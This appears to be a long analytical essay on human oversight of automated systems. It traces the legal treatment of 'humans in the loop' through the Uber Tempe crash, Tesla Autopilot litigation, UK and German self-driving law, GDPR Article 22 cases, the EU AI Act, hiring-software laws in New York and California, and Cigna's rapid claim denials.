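The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to act instead. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving. In later simulations, the Volvo's braking avoided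 Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

For most of the trip Vasquez was on the loop, because the car kept going unless she intervened. But once the system calculated that it could not avoid a crash, only she could brake hard, so for emergency braking she was in the loop. Uber's designers had left her to make the most urgent decision of the trip after 19 minutes with little to do.

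The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and video from inside the car showed her looking down for nearly a third of the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

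Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then installed a tablet, which the NTSB accepted made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had more to do than before, had to look away from the road to record events, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or see the operator using a phone.

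The company also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It found them by reviewing video from cameras inside the cars, but it rarely checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever checked Vasquez's videos. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

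The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's light oversight of testing. The board does not assign blame, and US law bars using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

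Prosecutors from another Arizona county reviewed the case because the local county had a conflict of interest, as Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death* explains. In March 2019 they found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). They sent the case back to prosecutors in the Phoenix area to decide whether to bring charges. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that it was not known whether the Phoenix-area prosecutors were considering any against the driver. The decision on Uber came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company.

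Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) called her the "backup" driver. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how far someone who monitors a test car is responsible for its driving.

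Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She had a clear view and enough time to react, and she chose to stream a show at work. But Uber had already dismissed nine operators over phone use, so it could foresee that another would do the same. Vasquez was convicted and Uber was not criminally charged, although the NTSB had faulted both. Uber did face other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez and her colleagues.

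When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it gave its operators a new title, "mission specialist". As with "pilot monitoring", the new title came with other changes. Uber again put two people in each car, limited each person to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and capped the cars' speed at 25 mph. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. That person still had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It is hard to see what the new title added, since "mission specialist" describes that duty less clearly than "safety driver" does.

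### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, had at least three weeks of training, whereas a Tesla owner relies on the product's name, on-screen warnings and a manual that few people read in full to understand the system.

Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to stay attentive and be ready to take over at any moment. In court, the company has maintained that it never intended Autopilot to replace a driver's judgment and attention, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The name can be defended on the same grounds, but only if car buyers know that an airliner's autopilot also needs a pilot to monitor it.

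Some evidence suggests that the names of driver-assistance systems mislead drivers about how to use them safely. The NTSB warned that names such as Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist can add to public confusion, and cited research that Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2019. Teoh surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the makers. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other system. About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

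Autopilot was already famous in 2019, so some of these drivers were probably judging Tesla's reputation as well as the word. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem in 2020 by inventing two names for one real system. Some participants heard about "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on what the system could do, and others heard about "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more inclined to overestimate the system. That study had only 90 participants and changed the description along with the name, so it can't isolate the effect of the name either. Both studies also measured beliefs, and a driver who thinks a nap would be safe may never take one. Still, the results agree, and wrong beliefs about when it is safe to nap or let go of the wheel are dangerous in a car that needs constant supervision.

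California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted against the names Tesla used for its driving systems. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which the cars could not do. In November 2023 the DMV filed accusations that put Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state at risk. Tesla later changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

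After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the use of "Autopilot" misleading and unlawful, and proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings in December, but it permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla had stopped using the word to market its cars in California by 17 February 2026 and so avoided suspension.

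The case held Tesla accountable for its wording, but it did not change who is accountable for a crash. A Californian using the renamed software has the same duty to watch the road as before. The new name is more accurate, but it may weaken that driver's position in a later lawsuit. Someone who trusted "Full Self-Driving Capability" could argue that the name was misleading, whereas Tesla's lawyers can point to "(Supervised)" as a warning in the product's name.

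### The Key Largo verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides and injured Angulo.

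McGee admitted he was wrong to let the phone distract him, and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer and went to trial. In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in all. Tesla owed its 33% share of that:

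- about $19.5 million for the death of Benavides
- $23.1 million for Angulo
- $200 million in punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone

The damages against Tesla totaled about $243 million. The punitive portion was not reduced to match Tesla's share of the fault, because punitive damages are meant to punish. As a result, Tesla had to pay by far the larger amount, although it bore only a third of the responsibility.

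Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted in The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Autopilot was defective and that its very name showed Tesla's willingness to mislead. According to Electrek, the jurors also weighed internal Tesla evidence and the company's marketing, so the verdict alone can't establish how much the name mattered to them. It does show that a jury can blame both a driver for not supervising and the company that sold the system. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concluded that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver "may not hold water with juries".

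The judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The appeal was still pending that summer, and business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to what it saw as a new duty on carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry.

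In a second brief, announced in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis. It stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible, and also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The award depends on the second claim, because a company deserves punishment only for its own conduct, even when the driver bears more of the fault. If Tesla knew that drivers over-trusted Autopilot and sold it under that name anyway, McGee's carelessness would not excuse it.

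Legislators could also limit the companies' liability. A Florida bill would have done this for makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek, though its sponsor can file it again.

### Britain's user-in-charge

By contrast, Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out when a car is driving itself. While it does so, the Act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the driving, regardless of how well they supervised it.

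The protection applies only in a car that the government has authorised after it passes a "self-driving test". The test requires that a feature of the car can drive it safely and legally, without human control or monitoring, in particular places and conditions. A person becomes the user-in-charge only if an authorised feature is switched on and they are in the vehicle, in a position to take control, but not controlling it. The user-in-charge is therefore out of the loop until the car signals for them to take over.

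While someone is the user-in-charge, they commit no offence through the way the car is driven, so they cannot be convicted if it runs a red light. The protection can also continue after that status ends. If the car swerves into the wrong lane and the user-in-charge grabs the wheel a moment before a collision, the Act still protects them, provided they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver reasonably would.

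For everything else, the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The results look like this:

| What happened | Does the immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | Yes |
| The user-in-charge is drunk or has no licence | No, because the immunity covers only the way the car is driven |
| The car asked the person to take over, and the time allowed for this has run out | No, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation |
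| The car stops somewhere illegal and the person chooses to walk away | No |
| The car enters a toll road and nobody pays | No |
| The person tampered with the car so that the feature would work where it isn't authorised | No |

A defendant claiming the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, generally, that the period for taking over had not run out. The car's data will therefore matter a great deal. Someone who slept through a demand to take over could be in much the same legal position as a driver who fell asleep.

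A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, takes on responsibility for the driving. The law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, explains that this will usually be the manufacturer or developer. Cars that need no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, must also have a licensed operator. The operator handles tasks other than driving, such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

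If an authorised car kills someone through bad driving, the main response comes from regulators, who can investigate and impose sanctions. The company does not simply take on the criminal liability a driver would have. Regulators will measure the car against a statement of safety principles, under which it should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that ministers may also use the principles when deciding on sanctions. The Act separately makes it a crime for the company to hide safety information or give false information about safety.

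### Words that only some cars may use

Because the immunity depends on a car's legal status, drivers of ordinary cars may wrongly think they have it. The Act therefore restricts marketing too. Ministers can reserve particular terms for authorised vehicles, and a business that uses a reserved term to promote any other vehicle to British drivers commits an offence. Marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised car can safely and legally drive itself is also an offence, whatever words it uses. The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison, and directors and managers can also be guilty if they agreed to the offence or it happened through their neglect (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*).

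In July 2026 the government chose eight terms to restrict from 7 January 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists them as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". A carmaker can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because that describes one feature and does not suggest that the whole car drives itself.

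"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contains a reserved term, so Tesla probably could not use the name to sell an unauthorised car in Britain after that date, even with the qualifier in brackets. "Autopilot" is not on the list, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the wider offence and show that the name was likely to confuse drivers. Evidence like Teoh's survey might then matter. According to Pinsent Masons, the Department for Transport gave over-reliance, which also worried the NTSB, as one of its reasons for protecting the terms.

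The restrictions apply to sellers. Someone who believes an illegal advertisement and stops watching the road is still the driver, not a user-in-charge, and has no immunity, though a court might be more lenient because of the advertisement.

### Not yet in force

Most of this scheme still needs detailed rules. The government plans to put the safety principles before Parliament in 2027 and to implement the Act that year. In July 2026, Simmons & Simmons described the marketing rules and a permit system for automated passenger services as among the first working parts of the regime. The immunity had not yet taken effect, and nobody in Britain appears to have become a user-in-charge yet.

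The permits have been available since 15 May 2026, and the government opened applications for a pilot scheme a week later. But London's first robotaxi service, which uses cars from the British company Wayve on Uber's app, started in September outside that scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the service operates under the ordinary rules for private hire cars, which require a human driver. That driver has no statutory immunity and is in a position much closer to Vasquez's than to that of a user-in-charge.

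### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles with no driver in approved areas. Each must have a "technical supervisor", a person who is usually somewhere else and can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre remotely. The statute lists what this person has to do:

- When the car cannot continue by itself and proposes a manoeuvre, the supervisor assesses it and decides whether to allow it.
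- When the car signals that the driving system should be off, the supervisor switches it off without delay.
- When the car reports on its own condition, the supervisor assesses the report and takes any safety measures needed.
- When the car has brought itself to a safe stop, the supervisor contacts the passengers and arranges whatever road safety requires.

The supervisor is in the loop when the car proposes a manoeuvre. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the car waits for approval. The car drives the rest of the trip by default, and the supervisor does not have to watch it continuously. Most of these duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal.

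That is a much more realistic job than the one Uber gave Vasquez, who was supposed to notice by herself that something had gone wrong. But it only works when the car reports the danger. In Tempe, the tablet showed no alerts immediately before the crash because the system had not correctly identified what was in front of it. A German supervisor in the same situation would have had nothing to respond to and would probably have broken no duty. The list protects supervisors from blame for dangers the car fails to report, but it does not protect pedestrians from those dangers.

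Under German law, an injured pedestrian can claim compensation from the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that operates it. The keeper must pay for injuries the vehicle causes, up to a limit, even when the keeper is not at fault, and must also insure the technical supervisor. A human driver is presumed to be at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but a claimant who wants money from a technical supervisor personally has to prove that the supervisor was careless. The supervisor has no general immunity like the British one, and could be prosecuted for ignoring a signal and letting someone die. The statute sets out a short list of duties against which a court can judge the supervisor's conduct.

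### The same crash in Britain

If McGee crashed the same Tesla at a junction in Kent, he would legally be an ordinary driver, even if he were called a supervisor. Autopilot needs constant attention, so the car would fail the self-driving test. Prosecutors could charge him with causing death by careless or dangerous driving. His insurer would have to compensate the victims, who could also try to prove that the car was defective, much as the plaintiffs did in Florida.

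Now suppose the Act is fully in force and the car is authorised to drive itself on that road. McGee switches the feature on, drops his phone and bends down to find it. The car fails to stop at the junction and kills Benavides.

McGee is the user-in-charge, so looking for a phone is no longer a failure to do his job, and he cannot be convicted for the way the car drove. That would change if the car had told him to take over and he had kept searching until the time to do so ran out. It might also change because he had his foot on the accelerator, which, as Tesla stressed at the real trial, overrode the car's control of its speed. A user-in-charge must not be controlling the vehicle. If a British court decided that pressing the pedal amounted to control, he would lose the immunity, and because he is the one claiming it, he would have to prove that he had not been in control.

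Compensation would also work differently. Under an earlier British statute, from 2018, the insurer of an automated car pays people whom the car injures while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An English court would award far less than $129 million and be very unlikely to add punitive damages on the scale of the Florida award, but the insurer would owe the victims the whole amount. In Florida, Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation. The remaining $86 million was the share of McGee, the distracted driver, regardless of how much his settlement paid.

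The company responsible for the car would face an investigation and possibly sanctions. Unless it had lied about safety or withheld information, quite possibly nobody would be convicted. Benavides's family might find that hard to accept, since in Tempe there was at least a guilty plea. The British Act deliberately gives up convicting the person in the seat and relies on regulators to hold the company accountable instead, but no fatal crash has yet tested whether they will.

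## Decision laws in Europe and the United States: rules that depend on human involvement

Several laws give people rights against automated decisions but remove or reduce those rights if a human took part. A company that uses software to refuse loans or reject job applicants therefore has a legal reason to put an employee somewhere in the process and call that employee the decision-maker. Britain's self-driving law creates the opposite incentive, because someone accused of a driving offence would want to show that the car was driving itself.

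### "Solely" automated: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. The text calls this a right, but the EU's highest court reads it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. That reading comes from the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A company can make such a decision only in three situations:

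- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The company must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a human really takes part, although the GDPR's general rules on personal data still do. European regulators saw early that token human involvement could be used to avoid Article 22. Under their guidelines, last revised in 2018, human involvement has to be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

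### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a consumer is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

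If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, nobody could give OQ a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked. The CJEU thought this would let companies get around Article 22. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. The judges held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

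The CJEU looked at SCHUFA's calculation of a score rather than at how carefully bank employees read the applications. No human is in the loop when SCHUFA calculates a score, although there may be one when a bank grants a loan. A company can define a process so that it includes a human, but here the court defined it to cover only the calculation.

Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, since the ruling, the credit agency has had to comply with Article 22, not just the lender. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the article's three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that national law supplied one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

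An agency's duties therefore depend, awkwardly, on how its customers use its scores, which the agency may not know. Suppose one bank follows the score mechanically, while another reads the applicant's accounts and often lends to people with low scores. The same calculation could be a decision when the agency sends it to the first bank but not when it sends it to the second.

### Uber's two reviewers

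Uber used software to look for signs of fraud by its drivers, and two members of its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. Four drivers who lost their accounts went to court. In March 2021 an Amsterdam judge accepted that the two employees made the final decision, so there had been human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the case.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 about three of the four drivers, holding that the decisions to close their accounts were solely automated even though two people had approved each one. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how Uber's protocols required the reviewers to look at facts beyond the software's output. But Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers to hear their side. WageIndicator's *April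 2023* summary adds that the reviewers worked in Kraków, and that Uber failed to show that their checks were "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had interviewed the other driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that as human intervention. An interview is fairly weak proof, since the reviewer can still follow the software anyway. But it is evidence of what happened in that driver's case, which a protocol for how cases should be handled does not provide.

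Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, emphasises that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop". The rejection depended on the facts, and the court also noted the lack of examples or figures of cases where the risk team had talked to a driver before making a final decision. Uber might have won if it had kept records of reviewers disagreeing with the software.

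In two linked cases, drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked. The court found that several more decisions met the legal test, including assigning rides, calculating prices and estimating the probability that a driver was committing fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*. The companies had to disclose the factors behind these decisions and their general weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 it faced €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

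The rulings also made the word "solely" more important. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three cases, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's regulator had read the same provision more broadly in 2020 and granted an explanation of a partly automated decision. On the Dutch reading, a driver dismissed by the software can find out how it works, but one dismissed by a manager who studied the software's fraud score has no such right under this provision, even if the score persuaded the manager.

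### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions to block drivers' accounts. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator CNIL reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

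Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a separate collective claim under Article 22.

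The fine concerns missing reviewers, while the 2023 ruling concerned reviewers who were present but had not been shown to influence the decisions. Adding a person who just clicks through the cases would probably not have protected Uber from either. The GDPR puts these duties on the organisation that decides how to use the data, so the reviewers in Kraków did not have to answer to the drivers. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, only the operator faced criminal charges.

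### Britain: "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about the person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

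The new definition puts into the statute roughly what the Amsterdam appeal court had worked out from the old one. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had published similar tests before the reform, in its guidance on AI and data protection:

- Reviewers check the system's recommendation and do not apply it routinely.
- Their involvement is active, and they have real influence on the decision.
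- They have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.
- They weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data, and take other factors into account.

The ICO also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that reviewers aren't assessing the output, because a good system will often be right. But a reviewer who agrees with every one of 5,000 recommendations and has no notes on any of them will struggle to persuade a regulator that they were involved.

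The Act made the test for human involvement more explicit but reduced the consequences of failing it. The general ban now applies only to significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A company can make other automated decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British company therefore has less to lose than a German one if its reviewer turns out to be nominal.

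### The AI Act: oversight as a duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Adding a human does not release a company from this duty. High-risk systems include software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness.

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build in oversight tools or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

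A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A hiring score evaluates a person from their data, so a provider could hardly avoid the rules by calling it preparatory.

Baum and Laux argue that well-run monitoring under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the human approval that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. Read literally, Article 22 is satisfied if a human was part of the decision, whereas Article 14 requires a human who is ready and able to correct the system. Baum and Laux do not consider someone an overseer if they must approve every decision but do so without judgment.

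Companies may do no more than fill in the paperwork. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Human Interface* podcast, Laux imagined a company that gives its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, and then ticks the box for instruction. He said someone would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions worked, which is slow and expensive. The policy scholar Ben Green argues that oversight rules can even legitimise flawed tools.

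If oversight fails, the regulator can fine the provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The Act does not make the individual overseer personally liable, though an employer could still discipline them. It also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even if the decision was not solely automated. This fills part of the gap Metikoš identified, at least for those systems.

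Employers were due to follow the oversight rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and Laux attributed the delay to the lack of technical standards for carrying out oversight. Negotiators for the EU's Parliament and governments agreed in May 2026 on a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, so the duties do not appear to bind employers yet.

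### New York City: "substantially assist or replace"

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates hiring software through audits. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. "Assist" makes this sound much broader than "solely automated", but the city's detailed rules narrowed it to three situations:

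- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer uses several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a human's decision.

An employer with a covered tool must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Fines start at $500 for a first violation.

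The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. If a manager claims to give an interview as much weight as the score, the employer can conclude that no audit or notice is required. Outsiders have almost no way to check how the manager actually weighed the two.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

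Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the other 373 employers had broken the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether it applies to them. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it in a way that fell outside the definition. The researchers called this situation "null compliance". For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They also blamed unclear definitions, which left auditors, software vendors and employers to decide what the law meant in practice.

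The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

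Two complaints are poor evidence that employers were following the law. An applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software scored the application, so a system that relies on complaints will miss employers who tell applicants nothing. The 17 potential cases are more informative, but they are only potential because the auditors faced the same problem of coverage as the researchers.

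### California narrows its definition

California's privacy regulator changed its wording several times, and each version would have covered a different set of employers. Its first draft, in late 2023, included technology used to "facilitate" human decisions. A November 2024 version covered technology that "substantially" facilitated them, for example by producing a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor. After businesses objected to the breadth of the rules, the regulator dropped this part.

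The final rules, which the state approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then give notice before using it and explain on request how it worked in a person's case. They must generally also offer an opt-out, unless they let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

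Suppose a manager reads every CV but ranks the candidates mainly by their scores. The 2024 draft would have required the employer to give those candidates notice and information, but the final rules probably require neither. The manager's work is the same under both versions, so in this case the change of wording changed whether an applicant could demand an explanation.

Another California agency, the Civil Rights Council, took the opposite approach. Its employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to any automated system that makes a decision or "facilitates" a human one. An employer therefore cannot escape a discrimination claim by having a manager approve an automated score, even if the privacy rules no longer apply. Some other American laws, including several on insurance denials, require a human decision.

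### A recruiter who clicks "confirm"

Suppose a retailer with shops in Berlin, London, New York and Los Angeles buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting everyone below 60. A recruiter sees each applicant's name and score next to a button marked "confirm". She handles 300 applications an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each and no time to open the CVs. She has confirmed every recommendation for six months. An applicant who scores 58 is rejected.

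Nothing happens until the recruiter clicks, so by Baum and Laux's test she is in the loop. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, would classify her role as "trivial monitoring" if she can only confirm or delay a result, because she cannot change it. They treat that as a form of being on the loop, but the outcome of the applicant's case would not depend on either label.

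The outcome depends on what the recruiter does and which law applies. The table compares her with a colleague who reads every CV, gives it more weight than the score, and often overrules the software:

| Law | The recruiter only clicks "confirm" | Her colleague reads and overrules |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (Berlin) | The decision is probably solely automated, so the retailer needs an exception and must offer safeguards | Article 22 probably does not apply |
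| UK reform (London) | The retailer may automate the decision but must offer safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data | The safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply |
| AI Act (Berlin, once the duties apply) | The retailer has to assign oversight to someone who can really do it | The same duty applies, and the retailer is closer to meeting it |
| Local Law 144 (New York) | The retailer needs a recent audit, a published summary and notices | The tool probably falls outside the law |
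| California privacy rules (Los Angeles, from 2027) | The retailer owes notice, information and usually an opt-out or appeal | The rules on automated decisions do not apply |
| California employment rules (Los Angeles) | Discrimination law applies | Discrimination law applies |

In Berlin, the retailer might argue that automation was necessary because thousands of people had applied. It would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and it would still owe the applicant a chance to have a human look at the case. The SCHUFA ruling might also expose the software company to liability, but that is less certain, because SCHUFA produced scores for its own business and sold them to many lenders, whereas a software vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions. When it does, the retailer remains the main party answerable under the GDPR.

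The retailer can comply with New York's law by publishing an audit and sending the notices, without changing the recruiter's job at all. She can keep confirming a recommendation every 12 seconds. The applicant learns that a tool is in use and can look up its impact ratios, but gets no right to have a person reconsider the rejection.

Under all these laws, the applicant's claim or complaint is mainly against the companies, and the recruiter is a witness. A regulator would want to know how long she spent on each case, what she could see on her screen and what happened when she disagreed. Her six months of unbroken agreement would count against the retailer, as would the target of 300 an hour if her manager had set it.

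## Insurance doctors: measuring what an approver contributes

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna took an average of 1.2 seconds to deny a claim, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Patients have sued, and several states have since passed laws that require a clinician to make such decisions. Two Israeli engineers have proposed a formula for how much an approver contributes to the result.

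### 300,000 denials in two months

Cigna calls its review system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna can pay automatically. If it isn't, the software proposes a denial, and a Cigna doctor signs it.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At the average of 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that 50 took ten seconds.

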